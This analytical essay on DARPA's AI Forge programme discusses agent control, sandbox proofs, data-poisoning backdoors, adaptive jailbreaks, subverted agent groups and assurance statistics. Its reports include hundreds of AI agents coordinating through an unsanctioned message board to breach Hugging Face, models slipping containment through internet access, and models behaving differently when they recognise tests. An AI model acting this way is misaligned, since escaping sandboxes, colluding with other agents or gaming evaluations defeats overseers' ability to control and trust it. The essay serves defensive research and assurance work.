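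A random audit doesn't rely on the software to choose which actions to check. Checking 100 of the remaining 9,900 actions takes another 50 minutes and has about a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the same thing happened every day, that chance would rise to nearly 80 per cent after a month. Audits of this size can therefore reveal a persistent flaw in the sorting, but they will usually miss any particular dangerous action. Such events can be rare in practice, as in Anthropic's review, which found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If each incident took place in a single run, a random 1 per cent sample of the runs would have had a 97 per cent chance of missing all three.

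Some actions are also dangerous only in combination. The first post on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board was a note from one agent asking others for a missing file. Software that checked each action separately would probably not have flagged that note for human review, yet the board later allowed hundreds of agents to coordinate an attack. A better system would examine sequences of actions and what several agents are doing at once, which is harder and slower.

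A sorting error matters more when nobody can undo it. An analyst who later finds a report in the wrong tray can move it, but nobody can take back a secret that uncleared readers have seen. It would be safer to require approval for every irreversible action, however low the software estimates the risk of harm to be. If 5 per cent of actions are irreversible, the agency needs about four hours of someone's attention for every 10,000 actions, or it should give the agent fewer such tasks.

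### Correcting an agent while it runs

An agent can also go wrong without leaving its sandbox. DARPA wants mechanisms that detect when an agent deviates from what its operators intend and correct it immediately, often with incomplete information. It mentions three ways to intervene: overriding the agent's instructions, altering the activations inside its model, and taking away its tools.

Instructions are the easiest control to override. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. A hundredfold reduction applied to 700 attackers would also still leave seven. Cloudflare argues that operators should use a prompt to express what they intend, but never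 to enforce a limit.

Altering a model's activations is more direct, but concept swaps in Claude models failed in about 30% of trials, even on the better models. That is far too often for an operator who needs an agent to stop.

Taking away a tool works whatever the model does next, provided that software outside the model enforces the removal. In Cloudflare's design, the system removes an agent's permissions across the whole task after certain events, and the agent can regain them only through a newly authorised task. However, the interruption can itself do harm. A sorting agent that loses its tools halfway through moving a batch of reports might leave some in neither tray, and an aircraft can't simply pause. Engineers would have to design a safe stopping point for each job.

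Speed is the other difficulty. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, and 700 such agents would take 126,000. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, but automatic systems also make mistakes. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000 would interrupt an agent ten times in 10,000 actions. A research laboratory could tolerate these interruptions, but a military unit under fire might switch the monitor off.

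Better mechanisms alone would not have been enough in July. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on the evaluations involved. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It may give less warning of a new kind of misbehaviour, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight from this incident. The company also missed and failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In late May, a team had seen an agent using the message board, but the people who led the response to a security alert on 5 July did not know what the board meant. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

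These were largely failures to use tools and information the company already had, and no research project will prevent similar failures at another organisation. An agency that buys the best runtime controls to come out of AI Forge will still have to switch them on everywhere and make sure warnings reach someone with the power to act.

### Can anyone prove that a sandbox is secure?

DARPA's goals for sandboxes are hard to reconcile. It wants to go beyond best practices to "provably secure-by-construction" sandboxes, and asks how to guarantee containment without making the agent less effective on its mission. But at the end of the same challenge, DARPA sets the more modest goal of "the strongest possible evidence of security" and acknowledges trade-offs between security and performance.

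A mathematical proof can show that a design has a particular property if certain assumptions hold. Engineers might prove, for example, that a small program never passes a message to an address outside an approved list. The assumptions are often the weak point. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, which gives less assurance than a proof. But even a proof about the sandbox would not have covered the separate service that agents could reach from inside it, where they found previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's models didn't need a flaw in the sandbox software because they had an internet connection, so a proof that assumed there was no connection would not have applied, even if its logic was correct.

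OpenAI left that service accessible to agents because some tasks required them to install software. Removing it would have made the sandbox more restrictive but the agents less capable, which is the trade-off DARPA describes.

The conflict is sharper with classified information. A simple rule would treat everything an agent writes after reading a secret passage as secret. Engineers could plausibly prove that a sandbox enforces this rule, which would prevent the agent from copying the passage into a summary for uncleared readers. But the rule would also prevent the agent from writing them any summary after opening a single secret file. Every exception requires someone to judge that a particular sentence reveals nothing secret, and no proof about the software can show that the judgement is right.

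DARPA's modest wording is therefore the better guide for research teams. They could try to prove a few narrow properties, such as that the agent has no route to an outside network, and state the assumptions so that someone can check them in each installation. They would need monitoring, approvals and audits for the rest. They should also report how much useful work the agent can still do, because users would soon abandon a sandbox that stopped every leak by blocking half of the legitimate summaries.

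## Adversarial robustness: performing under deliberate attack

Adversarial robustness, the third thrust on the AI Forge list, concerns systems that someone is trying to make fail. The breaches of summer 2026 did not involve an enemy. DARPA defines adversarial robustness as an AI system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance under attack from "a thinking adversary". A system has integrity if it still works as its operators approved, without secret or unauthorised changes.

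### Bad weather, software faults and enemies

Reliability problems could cause the system that identifies vehicles from the air to miss a missile launcher. Fog could hide the launcher, but it hides delivery vans just as well, and engineers can use weather records to estimate how many vehicles the system will miss in a year. A software update could also crop every picture too tightly, but once engineers have corrected the code, that fault is unlikely to come back by itself.

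An enemy can try one camouflage net after another until a pattern makes an AI system mistake a launcher for a civilian truck. Suppose the system sees 10,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers. If fog makes it miss 2 per cent of vehicles at random, it will probably still find at least 19 launchers. The net could hide all 20 while lowering overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so a good average score is weak evidence of robustness to attack. Engineers can train the system to recognise that net, but the enemy can then look for another.

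Ordinary cybersecurity would protect the same system against someone who steals a password and deletes the launchers from its results. An enemy using the camouflage net doesn't need a password, because he only has to put something in front of the camera. In practice an enemy may do both, and the boundary between the two fields is unsettled. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) describes the April 2026 meeting of the Forum on Cyber Resilience, held at NSF's request. One session covered how AI security differs from traditional cybersecurity and AI safety, and another covered how older principles, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs, could carry over to AI.

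Four of DARPA's five robustness challenges concern attacks on training data, systems in use, groups of agents, and systems that keep learning. The fifth is measuring robustness well enough to certify a system, which is a matter of assurance.

### Poisoned training data

In the first challenge, the enemy can poison a model by slipping files into its training data. The aim may be to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. In the border example, a backdoor might make the agent treat every report that mentions a certain village as routine. If none of the agency's 10,000 archived reports mentions the village, tests on the archive will not reveal the backdoor.

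DARPA thinks nobody is likely to be able to guarantee the integrity of data collected from across the internet. It also claims that a "trivially small, constant number" of files can be enough to create a backdoor. It is surprising that this number would not grow with the size of the model, because a larger model learns from more text, and the extra clean text might be expected to dilute the poison. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model is a great many files.

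DARPA cites no study for its claim, but there is a good one. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI for the British government. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained models of each size on an amount of text suited to that size, and some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained every combination three times.

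The researchers chose a harmless, easily measured backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured how much the trigger increased the unpredictability of the model's text, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

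For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, a backdoor switched a model's output from English to German. In the other, further training gave finished models a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the second attack worked.

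These results support DARPA's claim for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They don't show that 250 documents could make an agent misfile reports about one village, because the researchers tested only a narrow set of behaviours and no agents. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

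DARPA adds that an attacker could design the files to be statistically undetectable. The study provides no evidence for this, since it left filtering training data to future work. Souly and colleagues even see an advantage for the defender, because the attacker has to choose the files first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

DARPA wants systems that remain safe to use when nobody can be sure the data is clean. It suggests, among other things, verifiably limiting how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model. For a small system, engineers could divide the training reports by source into 11 groups, train a model on each, and let the 11 models vote on the right tray. An enemy who controlled one source could change only one vote, so an eight-to-three decision would stand if two sources were corrupted. But poisoned files scattered across all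 11 groups could affect every vote, and few organisations could afford to train a foundation model 11 times.

DARPA also suggests training methods that are less sensitive to poisoned data, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even if nobody can find the poisoned files. Such tests are difficult because the tester doesn't know the trigger. In the *AuditBench* experiments on hidden behaviours, the investigator succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts with the best tool. That rate is useful for a first check but far too low to rule out a backdoor.

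### Enemies who learn from each attempt

Once a system is in use, the enemy can study its defenses before choosing an attack. DARPA's second robustness challenge concerns attackers who keep probing the system and changing tactics.

Many published defences do badly against such an adversary. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences, adapting their methods to each one, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Those figures may have been accurate for the attacks tested, which were a fixed list of old attacks or came from a weak attacker. Nasr and colleagues used considerable resources, so their result doesn't show that a casual attacker would do as well, but a foreign intelligence service can be expected to use at least as many.

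Government testers at CAISI similarly advise that evaluations should use attacks optimised for the system under test, because a system that resists the attacks in earlier evaluations may have other weaknesses. DARPA's SABER programme covers attacks on battlefield AI.

Even a low success rate gives little protection when an attacker can try many times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a month-long public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to hijack agents built on 22 leading models. More than 60,000 attempts, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since some attackers and targets are much better than others. But an attacker who learns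 from failures should have a better chance than this, and an automated attacker could make 100 attempts in a fraction of a second.

DARPA's goal is to raise the "computational and economic cost" of an attack while the system keeps doing its job, rather than to make the system unbreakable. Some evidence suggests that developers can do this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found universal jailbreaks, tricks that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But finding one for requests about biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

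That may be enough to put off an amateur, but an intelligence service can easily spare an expert for a day, and may be able to use the same trick until the defender notices. The time it takes to discover one attack is therefore only part of the effort. The attacker also has to find a new trick each time the defender detects and blocks one, so quick detection can make even an imperfect defence hard to keep beating.

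DARPA envisions two linked kinds of research. One would build detailed models of what an adversary knows, wants and might do over a multi-step campaign. The other would use these models while the system is running to recognise probing and respond in proportion to the risk.

The response has to be proportionate because false alarms are common when attacks are rare. Suppose five of the 1,000 reports the analyst receives each week are probes, and a detector catches 80 per cent of probes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine reports. If the system blocks everything the detector flags, the analyst loses about 20 genuine reports a week to stop four probes.

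An enemy could also exploit the blocking by planting text that looks like a clumsy attack in news from the border, so that the defence discards real reports of troops along with the fake ones. Sending flagged reports to the analyst would be safer, but the enemy could plant enough of them to use up the analyst's day. DARPA partly recognises this problem when it asks for countermeasures that adjust "without collapsing usability".

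### Groups with traitors in them

The third challenge concerns groups of agents in which the enemy may have taken over some members or may be tampering with their messages. The enemy can use the agents it controls to deceive the others. DARPA wants the remaining agents to isolate the subverted ones and complete the main mission, though perhaps less well. It also hopes for systems that are "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure.

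Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors and may say anything. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the commander's order.

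With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander orders Anna, a loyal lieutenant, to attack, while the other lieutenant, Boris, tells her that the commander ordered him to retreat. Either Boris is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Anna cannot tell which. She must attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and told Boris to retreat, Boris must retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

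Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they all end up with the same three orders and reach the same decision.

Lamport and colleagues proved the general rule. Without signed messages, a group that has to tolerate f traitors needs at least

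3f + 1 members

which is 4 for one traitor and 10 for three. The proof assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that everyone notices when a message is missing. The protection also takes many messages. Their method needs 9 messages to pass one order among 4 generals, but 3,609 among 10 if it has to tolerate three traitors.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit. Boris could no longer invent an order from the commander, and loyal generals could agree however many traitors there were. Since software can sign messages with little computation, a designer of AI agents should normally use signatures. But a signature proves only which agent sent a message, so an agent that has read a planted instruction can still send a false report with a valid signature.

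Agreement also doesn't make a report true. The generals' problem is to make sure everyone receives the same information, and a group can do that and still agree on a convoy that doesn't exist. Lamport and colleagues suggest combining the members' opinions by majority vote. As long as there are only a few traitors, they can then change the decision only when the loyal members are almost evenly divided.

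Agents built on the same model may break that assumption. Suppose 10 agents vote on whether to raise an alarm, and a planted text has a 5 per cent chance of subverting any agent that reads it. If the agents fail independently, the chance that four or more fail, which is over the limit of three, is about one in 1,000. But if all 10 run on one model and the text subverts either all of them or none, the chance is 5 per cent, about 50 times as high. Adding more copies doesn't reduce this risk. A group of 100 could tolerate 33 subverted agents, but there would still be a 5 per cent chance that all 100 were subverted.

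Real groups probably fall between these extremes, because agents on the same model may have different instructions and tools, and may not all read the planted text. In OpenAI's incident, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58 per cent) worked on the attack, whereas the rule for unsigned messages tolerates failures in less than a third of agents. These agents came from several models, so the incident doesn't measure the effect of sharing a model, but it shows that agents can fail in large numbers when they have similar training and can persuade each other.

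The obvious remedy is to use a variety of models. *The Forge*, an Australian defence website separate from AI Forge, recommends varied and independent channels so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system. Applying the 3f + 1 rule would then mean counting models as well as agents. If an agency split its 10 agents among four models, in groups of three, three, two and two, the failure of any one model would produce at most three traitors, which the group could tolerate.

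Different models are not fully independent either. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so poisoned documents on the web could reach several at once. Using four models also means testing and approving four, and a commander may not want to give a quarter of the decisions to the weakest. In its text, DARPA asks for protocols that work with untrustworthy participants, but doesn't discuss what happens when most participants share a weakness. A team working on the challenge could measure this by attacking groups of agents built on one, two and four models and counting how many agents fail together.

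### Should a model keep learning in the field?

In the last of the four challenges, the enemy influences the data that a deployed system keeps learning from, as when the decoys slowly train the aerial system to ignore a launcher. DARPA wants systems that can adapt to new conditions without picking up weaknesses.

DARPA's main argument that the benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks is that conditions in a contested environment can change faster than engineers can collect data and retrain a model. How convincing this is depends on how often they could retrain it.

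Suppose the aerial system loses half a percentage point of accuracy a day as the enemy changes its vehicles and routes. If engineers retrain it every 30 days, its accuracy will average 7.5 points below its best. With weekly retraining the average loss falls to 1.75 points, and with daily retraining to 0.25. Most of continual learning's advantage over monthly retraining therefore comes from updating more often. For slow changes like these, it is fairer to compare continual learning with weekly retraining, and a gain of less than two points may not justify giving the enemy a new way to attack the system.

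DARPA's view is stronger when changes are sudden. If the enemy introduces a new jammer that cuts accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent overnight, a system updated weekly is nearly useless for three or four days on average. Engineers could prepare an emergency update, but a unit that has lost its communications might not receive it.

DARPA could make another argument from its own second challenge. Once the enemy finds a net that fools a fixed model, the net will keep working until the next version, while a system that keeps learning might adapt sooner. But that system would learn from data the enemy can shape, and someone would have to tell it that the apparent truck was a launcher.

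Periodic retraining is useful mainly because engineers can inspect the data and test each new version before it goes into use, an advantage that Souly and colleagues attribute to the defender. Engineers cannot do this with a model that changes with every picture. Retraining alone does not remove poison, because the new version still learns from the same corrupted pictures. Adding more clean pictures may not help much either, if the findings of Souly and colleagues about language models also apply to images. Periodic retraining also suits certification, since an official can approve a particular version and know that it is the one in use.

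Saved versions also make recovery easier. According to GovSignals, the robustness thrust in Cycle 2 covers whether operators can "restore secure operations after compromise or disruption". Returning to an approved version is the simplest way to do this. A continually learning system could also save copies, but if it was poisoned gradually, engineers would have to work out which copy was the last good one.

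Some designs combine the two approaches. One copy of the model could learn every day while an approved copy does the work, and the learning copy would take over only after passing a test on 500 trusted pictures. Engineers would need to compare each new version's score with the original's, not just with the previous day's. On a test of that size, chance alone typically shifts a score of 95 per cent by about one point, so day-to-day comparisons would not reveal an enemy who lowered the score by half a point a day. After two weeks, the score would be seven points below the original's, which would be hard to miss. The test would still not detect a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the 500 pictures.

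DARPA's general statement is therefore too strong. Continual learning seems worth the risk where conditions change within hours, updates can't reach the system, and a mistake would not be disastrous, as when a radio learns to avoid jammed frequencies. For identifying targets, a fixed model with frequent, tested updates looks safer until someone shows that the defences DARPA wants will work against an adaptive enemy.

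The research doesn't depend on settling this question. Armed forces may adopt learning systems before anyone has made them secure, and methods for detecting slow poisoning would also help engineers who retrain their systems every week. A project could test DARPA's position by exposing both kinds of system to the same changing conditions and simulated enemy, then reporting how quickly each recovers and how often it is right.

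## Assurance: evidence that a system can be trusted with a mission

Even when engineers can explain, control and defend an AI system, an official still has to decide whether it is ready for a particular mission. Assurance provides the evidence for that decision and keeps the evidence current. In Cycle 1, DARPA ended each thrust with a challenge about evidence: how to judge scientific results that exceed human expertise, how to predict an agent's performance in the field, and how to measure robustness well enough to certify a system. In Cycle 2, assurance is a separate thrust.

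### From test results to an argument

*Testing* means running a system under chosen conditions and recording what it does. The sorting agent, for example, might misfile two of the 20 urgent reports in its benchmark.

*Evaluation* means judging those results against the needs of the job. Two misses in 20 might be acceptable if experienced analysts also miss two, but alarming if they miss none. An evaluation is limited by what its tests cover. If the benchmark contains no reports in the rare dialect, the evaluation can't show how the agent handles them.

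*Certification* is a formal decision, based on an evaluation, that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. It applies to one version of the system under the conditions the evaluators considered, and both the system and its operating conditions can change within weeks.

*Assurance* therefore has to continue after certification. MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) defines it as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. For the sorting agent, this could mean testing it again after every update and regularly searching the routine tray for missed warnings.

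An *assurance case* organises the evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. If the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and argues that current safety cases for AI alignment have significant limitations. A good case shows which test supports which claim, and which claims are only assumptions.

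The National Academies' 2023 report on testing AI for the Air Force predates agents that can work for days at a time, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In June 2024, MITRE held a closed meeting on assurance for more than 150 people from over 20 government agencies. Its summary called the science and engineering of AI assurance "nascent". The speakers generally agreed that agencies should assure particular uses of AI, not just models. By that standard, an agency that moved the sorting agent from the border to a naval blockade would need new evidence, even if the software stayed the same. Two years after the meeting, DARPA was still asking universities how to make test results predict performance.

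### How many clean runs are enough?

DARPA wants ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, which may not show up in an average score. The simplest way is to run the system many times and see whether it fails.

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, and testers can rule out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

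p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. If testers see one failure, they need about 47,000 runs in total.

The failure that matters is a missed urgent report. The analyst receives 1,000 reports a week, so 30,000 would arrive in 30 weeks, but if only 20 a week are urgent, collecting 30,000 urgent reports would take 1,500 weeks, or almost 29 years. Long tasks are also hard to test. If each run takes an agent a week, 30,000 runs take 577 years of agent time, although 1,000 copies working in parallel could finish in 30 weeks.

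### Why a clean record can mislead

The formula assumes independent runs, but a large number of runs may contain little independent evidence. Suppose engineers write 100 scenarios and run each one 300 times. If the agent's success depends mainly on the scenario, they have about 100 independent trials instead of 30,000, and can only show that the agent fails in less than about 3 per cent of such scenarios.

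More runs also don't help if the tests differ from the mission, because the formula gives the risk only for reports like those in the test. An enemy has no reason to send similar reports. An agent could sort every urgent report from last year correctly and still fail when the opposing army changes its vocabulary.

One partial remedy is to run the agent alongside the analyst on each day's incoming reports, without letting its choices take effect. This tests the agent on real, current data at no risk to the mission. But it can't show how people would behave once they relied on the agent, or what would happen after it put a false note in the archive.

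Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a different problem. Suppose an agent leaks a secret in one of every 1,000 real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, only 3,000 of 30,000 test runs are informative. If q is the share of tests that the agent recognises, the bound on its failure rate in real use becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × (1 − q))

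which is one in 1,000 here. Testers who ignored q would report one in 10,000. If the agent recognised 99 per cent of tests, only 300 runs would be informative, and this leaky agent would have about a 74 per cent chance of a perfect record. Even the corrected formula may be too optimistic, because the tests an agent fails to recognise are not necessarily typical of its real work.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it took a real target for a simulated one. Believing that a task is a test can make a model behave either better or more recklessly, so testers can't assume that their results err in one direction.

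In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set blocking thresholds for it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is difficult to measure. The easiest method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Penalising such remarks might only teach the model to leave them out, which would lower the measured rate without fixing the problem. OpenAI partly addresses this by recommending that automated graders not see a model's reasoning during training.

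### What existing tests have missed

Some tests give wrong results even when the model doesn't cheat. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 software problems. OpenAI reported that some tests were flawed and that problems had leaked into training data, and it recommended a different benchmark. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 problems had no faults.

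A model could therefore lose points for good work and gain points for remembering an answer. Anyone comparing two models that scored 80 and 83 per cent would not know whether the second was better at programming or had already seen more of the problems. An agency can avoid leakage by writing new problems in secret, but secret problems can have faulty tests too, and fewer outsiders could find the faults.

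Good tests can also fail to cover a new kind of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access.

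OpenAI concluded that gradual deployment is valuable. An agency could deploy the sorting agent gradually by first giving it to a few analysts who still read everything themselves. This approach is much less attractive for a system that guides weapons, because the first failure could kill someone.

### Predicting how an agent will perform

The last challenge in DARPA's control thrust is to build an evaluation pipeline whose results credibly predict an agent's performance. DARPA wants tests that are "dynamic and interventional". For the sorting agent, an interventional test might cut off access to the archive halfway through the job, supply two reliable sources that contradict each other, or change the definition of "urgent" without warning. Testers can then see which change causes a failure.

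DARPA also asks for closed-loop tests, in which the environment responds to the agent. If the agent asks a source for clarification, a simulated source answers, perhaps after a delay or with a lie. Such tests can show when an early mistake makes later ones more likely, which testing the agent on separate reports can't. Other parts of the pipeline would look for deception and for goals that drift over time.

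Interventions could also reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often rare failures occur. Suppose engineers have good reason to think that the agent fails only on reports written in dialect, which make up 1 per cent of the total. If it handles 300 dialect reports without a mistake, its failure rate on them is probably below 1 per cent. Its failure rate over all reports is then probably below one in 10,000, which the simple method would need 30,000 runs to show. But this works only if the engineers are right about where the agent fails. If it also fails on reports with unusual date formats, the estimate is wrong, and the 300 runs would not reveal the error.

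Dynamic benchmarks, which change to stay ahead of the systems under test, make scores harder to compare. If an updated agent scores 85 per cent on this month's problems and its predecessor scored 90 per cent on last month's, the agent may be worse or the problems may be harder. To find out, testers would have to run the old version on the new problems.

A project on this challenge should be able to show whether its predictions are right. Before a realistic exercise, the team could record forecasts of how often each of ten agents will fail, then compare them with the results. It should also check whether these forecasts are more accurate than ones from an ordinary benchmark, which costs less, because a more realistic test is worth the extra money only if it predicts better.

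### Benchmarks for systems under attack

The robustness thrust ends with a challenge to create metrics and benchmarks credible enough to support certification. DARPA wants an agreed classification of attacks, common measures of performance under adaptive attack, and test facilities that turn the findings of red teams, which play the enemy, into standard evaluations. It wants these to meet standards borrowed from cybersecurity, including repeatability and validity.

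It is hard to make a test both repeatable and realistic. A fixed set of 100 attacks gives nearly the same result every time, but it is poor evidence of how a system would fare against an enemy who adapts. A skilled red team is a more realistic opponent, but its results depend on who is on the team. Suppose system A resists 98 of the 100 fixed attacks but an expert breaks it in two hours, while system B resists only 90 but takes the expert 40 hours to break. A scores higher on the fixed benchmark, but an agency that expects determined enemies should prefer B.

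Testers could standardise the attacker's resources and leave the choice of attacks open. For instance, several teams might each have 200 hours, black-box access and the same computing budget, and the testers would publish the range of times the teams needed to break the system. This fits DARPA's idea of "stress-testing under bounded assumptions". A certifying official could compare those assumptions with the expected enemy. If a foreign service is likely to spend 2,000 hours on the system, the teams' failure to break it in 200 hours provides little reassurance.

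### Judging science that experts can't

The last challenge in the interpretability thrust concerns AI systems that do scientific research. Once these systems surpass human experts, nobody has correct answers to score them against, and it may take years to find out what the right answer is.

Some scientific results are easy to check even if they were hard to find. Software can verify every step of a formal proof, and a laboratory can repeat a measurement. DARPA's challenge covers both these results and explanations and research judgements, which are harder to verify. If an AI system proposes a new battery material, a laboratory can measure how much energy the material stores. It is much harder to tell whether the system correctly explained why the material works, or whether it chose the best experiment to do next.

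DARPA suggests structured advice from experts, AI-assisted evaluation and automated judges, along with ways to test the judges. Researchers could plant errors in sound work and count how many a judge finds. Suppose a judge finds 90 per cent of planted errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound claims. If it performed equally well on 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, it would reject 90 false claims and 45 sound ones, and accept 10 false ones. Only about 1 per cent of the claims it accepted would be false, so it could be very useful as a first check.

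The 90 per cent figure comes from errors people knew how to plant, so a judge may do much worse on errors no human would think of, which are the ones that matter when a system exceeds human expertise. Past discoveries could provide a harder test. Researchers would give the judge only the evidence available before a scientific dispute was settled and see whether it picked the side that proved right. But a judge trained on later papers may have memorised the answer, as models may have done with SWE-bench Verified.

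DARPA wants a "traceable evidence package" that identifies errors and combines uncertain human and AI judgements into an assessment. The package would in effect be an assurance case for a scientific result, which another laboratory could use to repeat the work and see where the judgements differed.

### Building a case from imperfect evidence

DARPA wants evaluation to support a broader assurance case that includes interpretability, monitoring and containment. Combining evidence can make it practical to support a claim that would take too long to establish through tests alone.

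Suppose the agency wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 urgent reports go unnoticed. By testing the agent alone, it would need a clean record on 3,000 urgent reports, which take nearly three years to arrive. But it could divide the claim in two:

1. The agent misfiles less than 1 per cent of urgent reports. This takes 300 urgent reports without a miss, or 15 weeks of them.
2. A daily check of the routine tray finds more than 90 per cent of misfiled reports. To show this, the agency could plant 29 urgent reports in the tray on different days and see whether the check finds all of them.

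Together, the two results suggest that fewer than one urgent report in 1,000 will go unnoticed. Each result has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined claim may be only 90 per cent. More seriously, multiplying the results is valid only if the check finds the agent's real misses as reliably as it finds the planted ones. If the check runs on the same model as the agent, both may misread the rare dialect, and the check will then miss the reports it should find. Writing out the case makes this assumption visible, so a critic can ask for evidence.

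Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that developers could use to show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

- *Inability*: the system is not capable of causing one.
- *Control*: safeguards would prevent one even if the system tried.
- *Trustworthiness*: the system could cause one but reliably won't.
- *Deference*: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe, which may matter if systems become much more powerful.

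As models improve, developers will find it harder to argue that their models are incapable of harm. Evaluation awareness especially weakens the argument that a model is trustworthy, since models that recognise a test may behave well because they are being tested. Engineers can examine a network barrier without trusting the model behind it, but they also need attackers to test the barrier by trying hard to get through.

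OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar division of work. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandboxes. As a model gets wider access during deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important. The same model can therefore need a different safety case at each stage.

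### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI published its first guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public. They call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, but it doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

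The technical guidelines are organised by the stages at which the July incident could have been stopped. Developers should check training tasks for opportunities to cheat, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and let models attack the sandboxes before an important run. Live monitoring should catch most misaligned actions, and records should be impossible to alter. The Indian Express pointed out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't address how a customer uses a finished model. A military agency would have to write that part of the assurance case itself.

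OpenAI also proposed that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. Any of them could veto the training run. The leaders of a run would answer for its safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

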